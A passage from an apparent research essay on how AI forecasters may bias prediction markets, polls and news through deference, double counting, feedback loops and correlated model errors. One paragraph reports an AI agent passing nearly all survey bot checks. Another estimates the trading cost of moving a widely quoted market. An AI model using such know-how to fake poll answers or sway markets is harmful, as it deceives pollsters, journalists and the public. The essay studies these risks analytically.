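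Spiro then asked three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the same questions. If people had been deferring to models, the crowd should have moved towards the models' answers. It did move slightly that way, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007) between the crowd's shift and the direction of the models' forecasts.

But a crowd that was simply learning the truth could also move towards the models, provided that the models were often right. Spiro therefore fitted an equation with a term for each explanation:

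shift = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier crowd forecast) + 0.023 × (model forecast − earlier crowd forecast)

Suppose the crowd forecast was 40%, the models' forecast was 70%, and the event happened. The equation predicts that the crowd forecast would rise by about 2.9 points, with only 0.7 of that due to the models' forecast. The coefficient on the models' forecasts, 0.023, is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). Spiro also found no significant change in how varied crowd forecasts were after the launch.

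This is weak evidence that models had no influence. If the true effect were the size Spiro estimated (0.023), a study like this would have had only a 23% chance of detecting it. With 179 questions, the smallest effect the study could detect with 80% power was 0.063, nearly three times the estimate. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give adequate power, but detecting an effect of 0.023 would take roughly 1,300, because the smallest detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

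The confidence interval, which runs from −0.027 to 0.073, is more informative than the power figure. At the upper end, a 30-point disagreement with the models would have moved the crowd's forecast by 2.2 points. The test therefore appears to rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Timing is a bigger problem than sample size. The "after" forecast dates from about nine weeks after ChatGPT's launch, before the models whose influence Spiro tested existed. Metaculus users in February 2023 could have consulted the original ChatGPT but not GPT-4o, so the test works only if the two would have given similar forecasts. The newer models' training data may also have included some of the outcomes. Spiro flagged 27% of a larger set of 568 questions as probable cases because all three models were extremely confident and correct. If a model was trained on the outcome, its forecast would tend toward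 the truth, which makes its influence harder to distinguish from forecasters' ordinary learning.

Metaculus was also an unlikely place to find deference to models, at least in 2023. A few people copying a chatbot's answer would barely move its median forecast, and users had little reason to copy one, since the crowd was more accurate. On the 568 questions, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 and the best of the three models scored 0.161 (lower is better). AI forecasters have since matched professionals, so a careful forecaster now has a much better reason to consult one.

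Spiro's other test compared the kinds of question that people and models got wrong. Spiro subtracted outcomes from forecasts and averaged the differences for each subject area. The errors below are in percentage points, and a positive error means forecasts were too high on average.

| Subject | Models' error | Crowd's error before ChatGPT (questions) | Crowd's error after (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
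| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 (16) | −8.1 (8) |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 (31) | +2.7 (15) |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 (34) | +16.8 (6) |
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 (20) | +1.7 (11) |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 (90) | −6.5 (19) |

The correlation between the crowd's errors and the models' errors fell from 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT to −0.28 for those that resolved afterwards. If people had been absorbing the models' biases, it should have risen. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training text, and that technology-minded forecasters may since have corrected for them.

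The reversal could easily be due to chance. Each correlation is based on five data points, and the change between them was not significant (p = 0.92). Only six health questions resolved after the launch, so if one of them had gone the other way, the crowd's error on health would have changed by 17 points. The evidence for the earlier resemblance is a little stronger (p = 0.053). That resemblance also makes AI influence harder to trace, because a crowd that makes the same mistakes as a language model may have been making them all along.

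### Chatbots and the stock market

Stock markets offer a better test, because ChatGPT sometimes fails during trading hours. If investors rely on it, their trading should change while it is down. Cheng, Lin and Zhao tested this, and their paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), reports that trading volume fell significantly during outages, especially for companies that had just released news. They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run.

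*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines whether ChatGPT makes small investors behave alike. It compares each of 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same time of day on the five previous trading days. During the outages, small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6%, the balance between their purchases and sales became more erratic, and share prices moved together less. The paper concludes that ChatGPT gives investors similar beliefs and so causes them to trade in the same direction.

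The drop in volume is plausible evidence that investors use ChatGPT. The evidence that it aligns their beliefs is weaker. He infers disagreement among investors mainly from unusually high turnover, which rose during the outages, while Cheng and colleagues found that total volume fell. Both findings can be true because He adjusts turnover for the market as a whole, but the difference makes turnover an awkward measure of disagreement. He also reports that the market-wide part of volatility fell by 27.5% during outages, a surprisingly large effect for a 5.6% drop in small investors' trading. Because market-wide effects reach every share at once, the 21 outages are closer to 21 observations than to the 1.6 million five-minute intervals in the sample. He also had no record of what investors asked ChatGPT or what it answered.

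Other researchers have compared trading before and after ChatGPT's launch. They usually measure order imbalance, the difference between purchases and sales as a share of all trades. If 70 investors buy and 30 sell, the imbalance is 40%. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, cites a 2026 paper by Wang finding that trading in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after the launch. University at Buffalo's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a study that similarly found that order imbalance increased after the launch and small investors' trades became more alike.

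Trading can become more one-sided without becoming worse. If ChatGPT helps a thousand people understand a company's accounts correctly, they will all want to trade its shares in the same direction. This becomes a problem when their shared interpretation is wrong. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* models both effects and predicts that markets become more efficient as adoption begins, then less efficient as correlated errors accumulate. It also reports that the efficiency gains peaked about ten and a half months after ChatGPT's launch, though a before-and-after comparison can't completely separate ChatGPT's effect from everything else that changed in those months.

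AI text also reaches investors who don't use chatbots. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied AI-assisted writing on two investment forums. On Seeking Alpha, where people publish articles about shares, the sentiment of AI-assisted articles predicted returns, and these articles were associated with better-informed trading by small investors. None of these stock-market studies tests whether the same holds for prediction markets. If it does, some of AI's influence on their prices comes from traders who don't know they have read AI-assisted writing.

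### AI answers in polls

AI outputs can enter polls as survey answers rather than forecasts. Many online pollsters use panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small payments. A panel member can paste the questions into a chatbot, or someone can register many accounts and have an AI agent fill in every survey. The invented voting intentions then become part of the poll average, which AI forecasters use as evidence about voters.

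Pollsters try to catch automated answers with trick questions, puzzles and checks for inconsistent replies. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys in the character of an assigned person, and it passed nearly all such checks. AI answers can therefore go undetected, but the experiment did not measure how common they are in commercial panels. Pollsters can't find out by counting the bots they catch, because that count leaves out the agents that pass the checks.

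False answers from AI agents can shift a poll slightly and a forecast based on it much more. If a fraction f of the answers are false, and support for a candidate is s among real voters and a among the false answers, the poll shifts by f × (a − s). Suppose a candidate would have polled at 52% in a two-way race, but 5% of the answers come from agents instructed to support that candidate. The result rises by 0.05 × (1 − 0.52), or 2.4 points, to 54.4%. If polls typically miss by 3 points, the candidate's apparent chance of winning rises from 75% to about 93%.

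Pollsters' weighting can make this worse. If young men rarely answer surveys, the pollster gives more weight to those who do, so an agent that claims to be a young man may count as two or three people. Averaging several polls would not remove the error if they drew on the same panels. AI answers that matched the opinions of real voters would leave the result unchanged, but would make the sample look larger than it was. Pollsters who recruit by post from lists of home addresses are much less exposed, because nobody can create a thousand accounts with them.

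### Odds in the news

Far more people see prediction-market odds in the news than trade on them. Polymarket has an exclusive deal with Dow Jones covering *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and MarketWatch, and rival platforms have similar partnerships with CNN, CNBC and Fox. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, list these deals and measure which odds journalists quote. They found 1,582 sentences giving market odds in 6,990 English-language articles from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned prediction markets, and matched 918 of the sentences to a particular market.

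Ibrahim and Zaki searched Polymarket's records for sudden price changes of at least five points that accompanied heavy buying or selling in one direction, and found 44,976. In the three days after such a change, journalists quoted the market's odds about a third more often than in that market's ordinary weeks. Ibrahim and Zaki call this only an association. News about the event could explain it without any influence from the price, because the same announcement would make traders buy or sell and journalists write.

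Whether journalists quoted a sudden price move depended more on the market's prominence, measured by past trading volume, than on the size of the move. A one-standard-deviation increase in prominence multiplied the odds of a quotation by 1.8, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the size of the move multiplied them by 1.2. Within a week, journalists quoted about 7% of the sudden moves in the most prominent fifth of markets and about 0.5% in the least prominent fifth.

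Moving a prominent market also takes more money. Ibrahim and Zaki had no historical order book data, so they estimated the cost from how far prices had usually moved for each dollar of net buying. A five-point move typically went with $5,171 of net buying in the least prominent markets and $56,927 in the most prominent. Dividing $56,927 by the quotation rate for the most prominent markets gives about $820,000, which they interpret as the amount of trading that goes with one quoted move. This ratio, which they call "epistemic leverage", is between $0.7 million and $1 million at every level of prominence.

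That ratio applies to a manipulator who moves markets at random and hopes for coverage. Someone who chose a single prominent market on a busy news day might need far less money. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that the buyer also receives contracts for the money and can resell them. In another respect the ratio is too low, because journalists quote prominent markets anyway. A rise of one-third in quotations after a move implies that only about a quarter of those quotations are extra.

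AI forecasters could produce such a move without anyone intending it. If several of them overestimate the same event and their users buy, about $57,000 of net buying could be enough to raise a prominent price by five points. That is about 0.01% of the $630 million that machine-run wallets traded in markets more than a week from settling. Other traders might push the price back, but a journalist who checked the odds before then would report the higher figure, and the article would stay online even if the price later fell.

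These data are somewhat dated. Ibrahim and Zaki could match only 13 of the sentences to a Kalshi market and left Kalshi out of their analysis, but by November 2026 Kalshi had most of the volume and EconoTimes was writing whole stories around its Fed odds. Outlets also reprint one another's articles. Ibrahim and Zaki removed the duplicates before counting, but an AI forecaster that searches the web may find five copies of the same story and treat them as five reports that the odds have risen.

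## What happens when the same evidence is counted twice

An AI forecaster double counts when it treats reports that rest on the same evidence as independent, for example by taking five copies of one news story for five separate reports. The resulting error depends on how the forecaster combines what it reads. If it treats a published forecast as new evidence and multiplies the odds, its confidence rises with every repetition. If it treats the published forecast as another opinion and averages it with its own, its confidence does not rise, but mistakes take a long time to fade. The worked cases below illustrate these mechanisms with invented numbers, so they do not show how strong either one is in real markets.

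### Multiplying the odds

Suppose an event has even odds until an article appears that supports it 4 to 1. The right forecast is then 80%. One AI forecaster reads the article and publishes 80%. Another reads the same article, finds the published 80%, and counts both, which gives 16 to 1, or 94%. A third combines the article with the published 94% and reaches 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². No forecaster can avoid the first term, and the second is the penalty for a wrong probability.

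| Times the article counts | Forecast | Expected Brier score | Kelly stake at a price of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.160 | 0% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 0.180 | 71% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.194 | 92% |

Triple counting has a fairly small effect on the Brier score but a large one on how much a trader would bet. The last column shows this for a trader who follows the Kelly criterion and can buy at the correct price of 80 cents. Triple counting would lead them to bet 92% of their money with no expected profit, and they would lose the whole bet one time in five.

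Overcounting grows faster when forecasters read everyone who came before them. Eyster and Rabin (2010) modelled this as naive herding, which Enke and Zimmermann (2013) summarise in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. People act in turn, each assuming that everyone before them acted only on private information. Suppose the first person has evidence of 4 to 1 in favour of an event, and each of the next four has independent evidence of 2 to 1 against it. The first person announces 4 to 1 and the second 2 to 1. The third multiplies those announcements to get 8 to 1, halves that because of their own evidence, and announces 4 to 1. By the same method, the fourth announces 16 to 1 and the fifth 256 to 1. The fifth person's forecast is therefore 99.6%, while the five pieces of evidence together support a forecast of 20%.

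### Averaging with the last published forecast

The averaging case runs in rounds and uses log-odds. AI forecasters hold a share s of the aggregate, and people hold the rest. Each AI forecaster puts weight L on the aggregate's last value and the remaining weight on its own evidence, x. People ignore the aggregate and supply their own evidence, y. After round t, the aggregate is

a(t) = s[L·a(t−1) + (1−L)x] + (1−s)y

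It settles at the value a* that a further round would leave unchanged. Setting both a(t) and a(t−1) to a* and solving gives

a* = [s(1−L)x + (1−s)y] / (1 − sL)

The weights on x and y in the numerator add up to 1 − sL, so a* is a weighted average of x and y and always lies between them. This is why repetition does not inflate confidence here.

Subtracting a* from both sides of the first equation shows how fast an error fades:

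a(t) − a* = sL·[a(t−1) − a*]

The feedback gain, sL, is the share of a change in the aggregate that carries over to the next round because forecasters read the aggregate. If s and L are both 0.9, the gain is 0.81 and an error takes about 3.3 rounds to halve. With this gain, if a false rumour lifts the aggregate from 70% to 90% and everyone then learns it is false, the aggregate is still at 83% three rounds later and at 73% after ten. True news takes effect just as slowly, so evidence that should move the forecast by one unit of log-odds moves it by only 0.19 in the first round.

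The models' own evidence also gets too little weight. With these values, AI forecasters make up 90% of the aggregate, but once the aggregate settles, their evidence has a weight of only 0.09/0.19, or 47%. People make up 10% of the aggregate and get the other 53% of the weight. If people make a lasting mistake, its effect on the aggregate grows to more than five times its initial size as AI forecasters pass it on.

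In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market and found that a rich trader with a mistaken view moved the price further, and for longer, when other traders herded towards the price and were slow to learn.

### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

Many AI forecasters, like Bridgewater's, correct for hedging by moving their final answer away from 50%. Alur and colleagues give the example of a 60% forecast for an event with a true chance of 85%. This adjustment can also restore confidence lost through averaging. If two independent articles each support an event 4 to 1, the right forecast is 94%. But two forecasters who have each read only one of the articles will both forecast 80%, so their average will also be 80%.

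An aggregator can make a forecast more extreme by multiplying its log-odds by a factor k greater than 1. If the forecast already includes the last aggregate, k multiplies that part too, and the feedback gain becomes sLk. With s = 0.8, L = 0.9 and k = 1.5, the gain is 1.08, so an error grows by 8% each round and the aggregate moves towards 0 or 100%.

The table shows an aggregate that starts at 60% when everyone's evidence, human and AI, supports exactly 60%. Throughout, s is 0.8 and L is 0.9.

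| Round | No push (gain 0.72) | k = 1.3 (gain 0.94) | k = 1.5 (gain 1.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 10 | 60% | 76% | 94% |
| 20 | 60% | 82% | 99.96% |
| Eventually | 60% | 87% | 100% |

Even a gain slightly below 1 is harmful. A push of 1.3 would raise a lone forecaster's 60% to about 63%, but the loop raises it to 87%. The aggregate then stops moving, so an observer could easily mistake it for a settled consensus.

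A runaway requires AI forecasters to dominate the aggregate, and there is no sign that they do in large markets. By Bitquery's count, 16% of the money in Polymarket's longer-term markets is machine-run. Even if all of it belonged to AI forecasters that gave the price a weight of two-thirds, the gain would be about 0.11, and k would have to exceed 9 to cause a runaway. A small forecasting site with many bots could come much closer to a runaway.

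Another limit is that traders can expect to earn more by betting against a mistaken price as it becomes more extreme. The loop also ends when the question resolves, and developers can then see that their forecasts were overconfident and reduce k. But this correction comes late, so a developer who chose k using forecasts made without feedback will have it set too high when feedback becomes strong.

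The order of the steps also matters. If a system pushes its own news-based forecast away from 50% before averaging it with the price, the factor k enlarges only the system's own evidence, and the gain stays at sL. Bridgewater's design applies the push last, so if the system has seen the price, the push also enlarges the price's contribution.

### Repeated averaging in networks

The averaging model is a variation on DeGroot's 1974 model, in which people repeatedly replace their beliefs with a weighted average of the beliefs around them. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, 2026) write the rule as p(t+1) = T·p(t), where p lists everyone's beliefs and each row of T contains the weights one person gives to the others. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and beliefs don't cycle, everyone's beliefs converge on a weighted average of the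 starting beliefs.

Those weights need not match the quality of the evidence. Suppose three people start with equally good evidence. The first gives equal weight to all three views, including her own. The other two each give half their weight to their own view and half to hers. Her evidence ends up with three-sevenths of the weight, or 43%, instead of a third. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, attribute this kind of influence to people failing to account for repetition in what they hear. In their model, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are, and a market price that every AI forecaster reads has about as many connections as a source can have.

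Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI system that averages the population's beliefs and feeds the average back to the population. They find that the system can bring the consensus closer to the average of all the original evidence, across a range of plausible networks, if it updates slowly enough. Above a certain speed, no choice of training weights works across the whole range, because the system is mostly averaging beliefs that it has just shaped. However, all the evidence in their model arrives at the start, so a slow system misses no news. In a prediction market, slow updating would cause the loss calculated above, so their result is not a good reason to slow AI forecasters down.

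### Experiments on people

Enke and Zimmermann tested whether people discount repetition when they have enough information to do so. Participants guessed the number of items in an imaginary container from the estimates of four equally reliable computers. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, each of which averaged A's estimate with one other computer's. The instructions explained this, so participants could work out the original estimates.

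In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The group with intermediaries saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which have a higher average, 9.88, because computer A's estimate of 12 is included in all four. That group's median guess was 9.2, compared with 7.95 for the group that saw the original estimates. The true number was 10, so double counting happened to help in this round, but it reduced people's earnings over the whole experiment.

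In the appendix to the published version of their paper, Enke and Zimmermann score the error from 0, for a correct answer, to 1, for ignoring the overlap completely. The median participant scored 0.68, and tripling the rewards only reduced this to 0.65. The median fell to 0.09 when participants got a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do. Participants also did well when the intermediaries just multiplied each estimate by 1.5. These results suggest that most people could do the arithmetic but did not notice the overlap.

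People may count the same evidence twice even when the overlap is pointed out to them. In one study, 284 people estimated Germany's economic growth in 2012. Some read only an article about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes, and their median estimate was 0.82%. Others also read about a forecast of 1.3% that one of those institutes had published a month earlier. The joint forecast already included that institute's view, but the second group's median was 1.1%. The median was also 1.1% in a third group, whose articles came with a summary pointing out the overlap. An AI forecaster faces the same problem when it reads a crowd median and then a forecast by one member of the crowd.

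Trading did not remove the error either. Groups of four buyers and four sellers traded assets whose value was the true number from the guessing task. When their information overlapped, prices typically ended about 60% of the way from the correct value to the value that double-counting would produce, and they did not improve over ten rounds. This was a hard test for a market because all the traders had the same information and none could both buy and sell, so a trader who understood the overlap had limited ability to correct the price.

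*Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) found that people gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated signals but discounted weakly correlated ones too much.

### Experiments on language models

Some current language models handle overlap almost perfectly when told exactly how large it is. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave four models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if they are uncorrelated, one if they are copies, and 1.70 if their correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave them almost exactly the correct weight.

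Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three pure copies as about 2.9 reports, enough to raise a 65% chance to 86%, but GPT-6 Luna gave three partly correlated reports less weight than a single report deserves. Shao and colleagues ran Opus and Sol with low-effort reasoning and Haiku and Luna with reasoning off, so the difference between the two pairs may be due to reasoning rather than to the models themselves.

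Telling a model to count each source once is a risky remedy because it can worsen forecasts when the reports are independent. In that case, Opus and Sol followed the instruction, and their expected Brier scores worsened by 0.044, more than the 0.034 by which triple counting worsened the score in the article's example. For Haiku, the instruction improved the score by 0.030 when the reports were copies and worsened it by about as much when they were independent.

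Forecasters aren't told how correlated news stories are, and many stories are copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) detected a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 articles from 2017 to 2019. The paper also tested whether models would accept false claims about invented people. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. When a note said that all three were reprints of one wire story, it still accepted 82%. After ten copies, it accepted only 50%.

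Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the same note. It accepted 64% of the claims after one report, but none after three copies of the report with the note. Three copies are at least as strong evidence as one, so the model was rejecting the evidence instead of counting it once. The models tested are older and answered true or false instead of giving probabilities, but the results show that models can ignore a warning about copies or overapply it.

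Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the feedback loop in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. They trained two small models to estimate probabilities, then gave them chains of up to eight reports that added no evidence and quoted the model's own previous answer. Although the prompts showed which earlier report each one came from, the models' answers had moved by about one unit of log-odds on average after eight reports, enough to turn 80% into either 92% or 60%. Huang and colleagues then trained the models to give the same answer whenever the underlying evidence was the same. This cut the drift by about 90% and left the models responsive to new evidence. The method relied on prompts that identified the source of each report, information that web pages often lack.

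### What the aggregate already contains

A forecaster must know how much of its evidence is already in the aggregate to discount that evidence correctly. Suppose a market price is 75%, or 3 to 1, and an AI forecaster finds an article that should double the odds. If traders have not taken the article into account, the right forecast is 6 to 1, or 86%. If the price already fully reflects the article, the right forecast is still 75%. In general, the forecaster should add to the price's log-odds only the part of its evidence that the price does not already reflect.

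It is often hard to judge how much of the evidence is being counted twice, because sources can overlap partially. Wittgenstein imagined a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) adds that two newspapers relying on the same wire report would give him more evidence than two copies of one paper, but less than two papers with independent reporting.

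Publication dates can help a forecaster judge whether the price it was shown already reflects an article. An article published after the price was recorded cannot have influenced it. For an older article, the forecaster can check how far the price moved when the article came out. Double counting may explain why GPT-5.1's revisions to the market price made it less accurate in Kim and colleagues' earnings-call experiment, since the traders could have read the same news and transcripts. But poor judgment about evidence the price didn't yet reflect would produce the same result.

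The timing of a price move does not show its cause, and the right response depends on the cause. Suppose an aggregate rises from 75% to 77% overnight. If an AI forecaster caused the rise by counting old speeches again, as in the opening Fed example, the right forecast is still 75%. But if forecasters averaged new evidence with yesterday's aggregate, at a feedback gain of 0.81, most of the effect of that evidence is still to come, and the forecast should be above 77%. Under the averaging model, the current evidence supports log-odds of [a(t) − sL·a(t−1)] / (1 − sL), which is a probability of 84%.

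## Shared errors across AI models

Two AI forecasters can make the same mistake without reading each other's forecasts. They learned from much of the same text, so they may have the same gaps in their knowledge and the same habits of judgment. The three models Spiro tested came from different companies, and on average they overestimated probabilities on technology questions by 25 percentage points.

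Shared errors make the feedback loop harder to correct. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that a company will release a product by June, but one AI forecaster estimates 60% and its users push the market price up to 50%. A second AI forecaster, from another developer, then reads the price. If its errors are independent of the first forecaster's, its own estimate will probably be below 50%, and its users will push the price back down. If it has the same bias, it will also estimate 60%. The higher price then seems to confirm an estimate it reached separately, and its users push the price up further.

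In the averaging model from the previous section, if AI forecasters make up half of the aggregate and give half their weight to its last value, their own evidence ends up with a third of the influence. Independent errors cancel when there are many AI forecasters. But if they all overestimate by 0.6 in log-odds, the aggregate settles 0.2 too high, enough to turn 50% into 55%. Neither more rounds nor more forecasters with the same bias will remove the error.

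### The effective number of forecasters

A short formula converts error correlation into a number of independent forecasters. Suppose that N forecasters have errors with the same variance v, and that every pair has an error correlation of r. The variance of their average error is

v × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

The 1 comes from each forecaster's own variance and the (N − 1)r from what each one shares with the others. A group of M independent forecasters would have a variance of v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

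M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965. As N grows, M approaches a ceiling of 1/r.

| Error correlation | Three forecasters are worth | Ten are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

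The formula applies to a simple average of equally accurate forecasters. A weighted average can do better if some forecasters are more accurate or less correlated with the rest.

### Three models on Metaculus questions

The 0.77 in the table is the average error correlation between pairs of models in Spiro's first study. Spiro gave the three models the titles and background text of 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models could not search the web, and each gave a single probability for each question. The error correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

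At a correlation of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Spiro's figure of about 1.3 is the upper limit, which would require an unlimited number of such models.

When Spiro excluded the 154 questions whose outcomes all three models had probably seen in training, the average correlation barely changed, at 0.78. This check doesn't exclude questions whose outcomes only one or two of the models had learned, but those would tend to make the models' errors less alike.

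All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. The correlation does not capture this, because it measures how errors vary around each model's average. The average of the three models' forecasts would still be about 11 points too high, so in that respect the effective number is too high.

For comparison, Spiro cites a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick for an error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between people in a crowd. At a correlation of 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters.

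### Errors that nobody could avoid

Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when no one has made a mistake. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both are off by 50 points in the same direction on every toss. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither could have done better. Part of the error correlation on real questions arises in a similar way, because all forecasters lack the same information about the future.

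The Metaculus crowd's accuracy gives a rough estimate of the unpredictable part of the models' errors in Spiro's data. After removing each model's average bias, the variance of the models' errors was about 0.163. The crowd's Brier score on the same questions was 0.084. If the crowd's forecasts were the best anyone could have made, 0.084 of the variance was unpredictable and common to all three models. Removing it still leaves a correlation of about 0.53 between the models' avoidable errors, which would make the three models worth about 1.5 independent forecasters. The crowd was surely not perfect, so less of the variance was unpredictable and the correlation was probably higher than 0.53.

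The same problem makes the human figure of 0.1 to 0.3 hard to interpret. It is comparable with 0.77 only if it also comes from probability forecasts scored against yes-or-no outcomes. Other evidence suggests that human forecasters' errors can be much more correlated. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) studied the COVID-19 models that research teams submitted to a US government forecasting project. One cluster of 14 models had an average error correlation of 0.86, although an algorithm had grouped them because they were similar. Combining models improved accuracy by 34%, whereas combining unbiased models with independent errors would have improved it by 97%.

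Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that individual human forecasters also tend to miss the same questions. Among the most accurate tenth, all three members of a group missed the same question 2.95% of the time, about twenty times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

*Partial Information Framework* (2015) analysed forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters, and found that those who knew more inevitably had more information in common with everyone else. A reader can't separate this common information from the rest of a forecast. As *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out, any weight the reader gives to a forecast applies equally to what everyone knows and to what only that forecaster knows.

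### Measurements on newer models

Spiro's models are at least two years old. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models from 2025 and two older Qwen models from Alibaba on Polymarket questions, also without search. Its correlations are not directly comparable with Spiro's because they are based on squared errors, which measure how far a forecast missed but not in which direction.

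| Pairs of models | Events before 2025 | Events after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| The two Qwen models | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| One Claude and one Qwen | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The Claude models' training data probably covered many of the earlier events, but it didn't cover most of the later ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the models hedged in similar ways on events whose outcomes weren't in their training data. If every model forecasts 30%, each has a squared error of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, so their errors match perfectly. Much of the rise may therefore come from the models' shared lack of information about the later events. However, one Claude model's training data ran to January 2026 and may have covered some of those events, so the comparison is imperfect.

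Beaumaster and Schrater tested newer models, but in cooperative games rather than forecasting. Three copies of a model each had to infer a hidden trait of the same teammate, such as which convention the teammate used for giving hints. A single copy was wrong 32% of the time for GPT-5.4-mini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three copies were wrong fell much less, from 16% for GPT-5.4-mini to 9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the errors had been independent, those rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.

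When one copy of the weaker model was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time, compared with about four times in five for the stronger model. The stronger model is still the better choice because it made fewer errors, both shared and unshared. But a second copy of it is less likely to catch the errors that remain, which matters if the first copy's forecast has made the price wrong.

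### Capability and shared errors

More accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies make the models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

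Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each characteristic of the models contributed to agreement. In the set of 71 models, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 13 points, to roughly 74%. Choosing a model from a different company therefore gives less protection than it appears to if all the candidates are strong. In the larger set, models also agreed more often if they had the same basic architecture or were similar in size.

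Part of this pattern has a less worrying explanation. Strong models get the easy questions right, and the questions they still miss may have an especially tempting wrong answer or an error in the answer key. Two strong models could agree on those without having become more alike in general. But this does not easily explain every case. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

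Spiro suggests three reasons models from different companies might make similar errors: they train on much of the same internet text, they learn from human ratings to give similar kinds of answers, and they use similar architectures. Spiro's study can't separate these causes.

### Copies of one model in a simulated market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trading could turn many copies of a model into a useful crowd. The agents were copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each question had one correct and one incorrect answer. Each agent started with $100, saw the current price, and bet only if its stated confidence in an answer was higher than the price. Each question had three rounds of trading, and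 agents kept their winnings for later questions, so those with better records gained more influence.

| Agents | Market accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no market) | 70.2% | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

Adding agents made no clear difference to accuracy, and no market did better than a single agent. The average error correlation between honest agents was 0.70 across the main experiments. At that correlation, ten agents, or even a thousand, are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

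Following the price they saw seems to explain little of the agents' similarity. When copies of the same model answered separately, their errors still had a correlation of 0.59 in one test and 0.65 in another.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers train a model to favor answers that people or another model rated higher. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the model with 70 billion. The rise was larger in a third comparison, from 0.18 to 0.64, but the version without preference training was right only 54% of the time, so many of its answers were close to guesses.

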